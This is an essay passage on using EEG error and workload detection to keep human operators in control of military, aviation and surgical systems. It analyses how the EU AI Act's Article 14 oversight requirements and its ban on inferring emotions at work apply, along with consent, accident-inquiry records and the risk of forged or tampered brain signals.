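The best argument for detecting doubt is that human control may already be nominal. Enemark describes incidents in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it misidentified friendly aircraft, probably because they trusted it too much. A pilot who approves a target in half a second, during a stream of alerts, may hardly have made a judgement. A pause at the right moment would give the pilot a reason and the time to look again.

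Gielas also argues that a passive interface could detect when one soldier is overwhelmed and pass the decision to another who is under less stress. The software might help people distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, but people would still make the ethical decision. However, the second soldier would first need time to understand the situation.

Enemark also cites researchers who reach the opposite conclusion. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle argue that brain interfaces could keep a responsible person involved in decisions. Binnendijk and colleagues at the research organisation RAND predict that these interfaces could become the only way for people to keep pace with machines in war.

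Current decoders are too weak to time a pause well, though the argument for such a pause is persuasive. If a system paused at every flag from the classifier in the September 2026 drone study by Baker and colleagues, it would pause about 38 times in 100 dim-light decisions, and about 10 of those pauses would follow wrong decisions. Pausing after 38 decisions chosen at random would catch about 8 wrong ones. When there is time for that many pauses, asking the operator to confirm every strike would be a simpler safeguard.

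### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

In civilian uses, the European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
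- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Article 14 does not forbid a neural trigger, and an error detector that halts a machine might qualify as a "similar procedure". But overseers must also be able to decide to override the system, and an error-related potential is involuntary. A neural trigger could therefore supplement a manual control but probably not replace it. No court has had reason to settle this, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

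The article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A detector that is right 54% of the time, like the one in the drilling experiment, would contribute little to that oversight. If a decoder can stop or reverse the machine, the overseer has to understand the decoder too, including its error rates, and be able to overrule it. A forced handover that the operator cannot reverse would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. A surgical robot would also need a safe state to stop in, and freezing the instrument in place may not be safe.

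Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. A group score weighted by neural confidence, like the one in the Essex face search, would not replace those two confirmations.

### When the Act applies, and to what

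The requirements were due to take effect earlier, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Its main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The position now differs by field:

| Use | How Article 14 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, including permitted emotion recognition | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
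| AI in medical devices, where it counts as high-risk | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in industrial machinery | Through new machinery rules, which must reflect its requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in aviation | The Commission must take it into account when writing aviation rules | No single date |
| Exclusively military systems | Excluded | None |

The Act is therefore weakest in two of the fields where researchers most want to use brain signals. In aviation, the phrase "take into account" leaves regulators room to decide what human oversight should involve. The Act's text, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, public international law is the more appropriate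 framework for military AI. But a company that sold the same fatigue monitor to an air force and an airline could not rely on the military exclusion for the airline's version.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software intended only to assist users or optimise performance does not qualify. A manufacturer might therefore market a workload monitor as a performance aid to avoid high-risk status, but this would make it harder to claim the safety exception to another part of the Act.

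### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The Guidelines treat EEG as biometric data, so the ban can cover brain monitoring. Whether it covers a particular system depends on what the software infers:

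| What the software infers | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A pilot's fatigue, to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| An employee's boredom or anxiety | Banned, unless it poses a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines |
| Employees' general stress levels | Banned |
| Students' interest and attention | Banned in general |
| Mental workload | Not mentioned in the Guidelines |
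| That a person has noticed an error | Not mentioned, but the Act's preamble lists surprise as an emotion |
| An intention, such as braking | Disputed |

Researchers have not cleanly separated the brain's response to an error from its response to a surprise, so a factory that used error-related potentials to correct a robot could face a dispute over whether it was inferring an emotion.

The dispute about intentions comes from the Act's wording. Its definition of "emotion recognition system" includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that the text appears to leave intentions out.

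The Commission also interprets the safety exception narrowly. It covers threats to life and health, but not to property. Monitoring must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and accompanied by safeguards, which could include a written expert opinion. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. None of the experiments on adaptive automation compared an EEG trigger with the same aid triggered by task data, so they do not show whether task data would work as well. An air traffic centre that wanted to monitor boredom would have to explain why regular periods of manual work would not be enough.

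The ban also covers vocational training, so it could apply to a flight school that adjusted exercises to its students' attention. The Commission allows emotion recognition for some role-play exercises, provided the results cannot affect a student's assessment or certificate.

### Consent under command or employment

An operator who could lose a job or posting for refusing to wear a sensor has not freely agreed to wear it. James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking personally, told Military Times that any use of neural data requires "ongoing, active informed consent", with a chance to opt out without penalty. That condition is hard to meet in the armed forces, because a commander might not punish a pilot who refuses but could still choose someone else for the next mission.

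Agreeing to brain monitoring also has risks. EEG can reveal epilepsy and mild cognitive impairment, so a pilot who accepts fatigue monitoring might receive a diagnosis that ends their flying career. The neurologist Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, also warns that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains cannot reach a desired state through training.

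A voluntary scheme has a safety drawback, though, because the people most worried about what a recording might show have the strongest reason to refuse, and some of them may be the people who most need monitoring. An employer could reduce this risk by offering those who refuse an alternative, such as extra rest or a simple reaction test, and by keeping the recordings away from managers.

UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation calls for workplace use to be strictly voluntary, with the ability to opt in and out, according to a summary from the UK National Commission for UNESCO. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it also calls on countries to prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use the technology for enhancement. Smedley (2025) reports that it warns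 against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile employees.

None of this gives a pilot or surgeon a right they could enforce in court. UN News (2025) describes the Recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies, although Smedley writes that it "entered into force" on 12 November. The Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026) list coercion and use in military or security settings among the risks of neurotechnology, but a country would need its own law or military regulations to restrict either.

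### Recordings in discipline and accident inquiries

A system that monitors an operator during a flight can leave a record for anyone who later investigates the flight. Gielas suggests that logs of stress and mental load could help show whether a soldier's action was deliberate and informed, and so distinguish an honest mistake from misconduct. She also warns that routine recording could expose soldiers' private mental states to surveillance and coercion.

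Current decoders cannot support conclusions about one person's decision. In the September drone study, a flag from the classifier raised the probability that a dim-light decision was wrong from about 22% to only 28%. The classifier also estimated whether the decision was correct, not whether the person knew it was wrong. An investigator who wants to know what the operator believed would learn more from the display, the radio messages and an interview.

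A longer record of workload might be more useful, especially to the operator. A controller could use it to support a claim that they had been overloaded for an hour and that managers had ignored the warnings. But managers could use the same record to argue that the controller was unfit for the job. The rules on access therefore need to exist before an accident, when neither side knows whom the record will help. Aviation's restrictions on using cockpit voice recordings outside safety investigations are a possible model.

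The Commission's Guidelines partly address this. An employer who relies on the safety exception to the emotion ban may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance. A fatigue monitor falls outside the ban, so this restriction does not cover its recordings, though the employer would still have to comply with the EU's general data protection law.

Protection in the United States is patchier. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, regulates healthcare providers but not most makers of apps and consumer wearables. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. Colorado's law generally excludes people acting as employees, and its neural data provision covers only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone. California's law covers employees, but only at private businesses above a certain size.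 Neither law was designed to govern the armed forces. In September 2025, senators introduced the MIND Act, which proposed that the Federal Trade Commission study how to regulate neural data. Even if Congress passed it, operators would gain no rights unless the study led to further rules.

### Tampering with the signal

If a brain signal can stop a machine, anyone who can forge that signal can stop it too. Afina argues that military brain interfaces must be highly secure against hacking. An enemy could use false signals to cancel lawful strikes, and a colleague with access to the logs could make an operator appear to have ignored their own doubts. Operators could also disrupt their own readings, since clenching the jaw is enough to contaminate an EEG recording.

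Neurable, whose headphones the US Air Force is studying, told Military Times that its sensors discard EEG data its software does not need and that it encrypts the rest in transit. Its co-founder Adam Molnar said a hacker could not make sense of the data. Jared Genser, a lawyer who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, replied that better AI may eventually decode more from stolen recordings and trace anonymous ones to individuals. Pauzauskie noted that laboratory algorithms can already narrow down a person's identity from EEG.

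Encryption in transit protects privacy, but it does not prevent someone from feeding in a false signal at the sensor or editing the stored log. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, on the same delayed timetable as Article 14. An inquiry would need the raw EEG with tamper-evident timestamps, the exact decoder version and the threshold in use, so that an independent expert could rerun the software and check whether it had detected doubt in the operator's signals.
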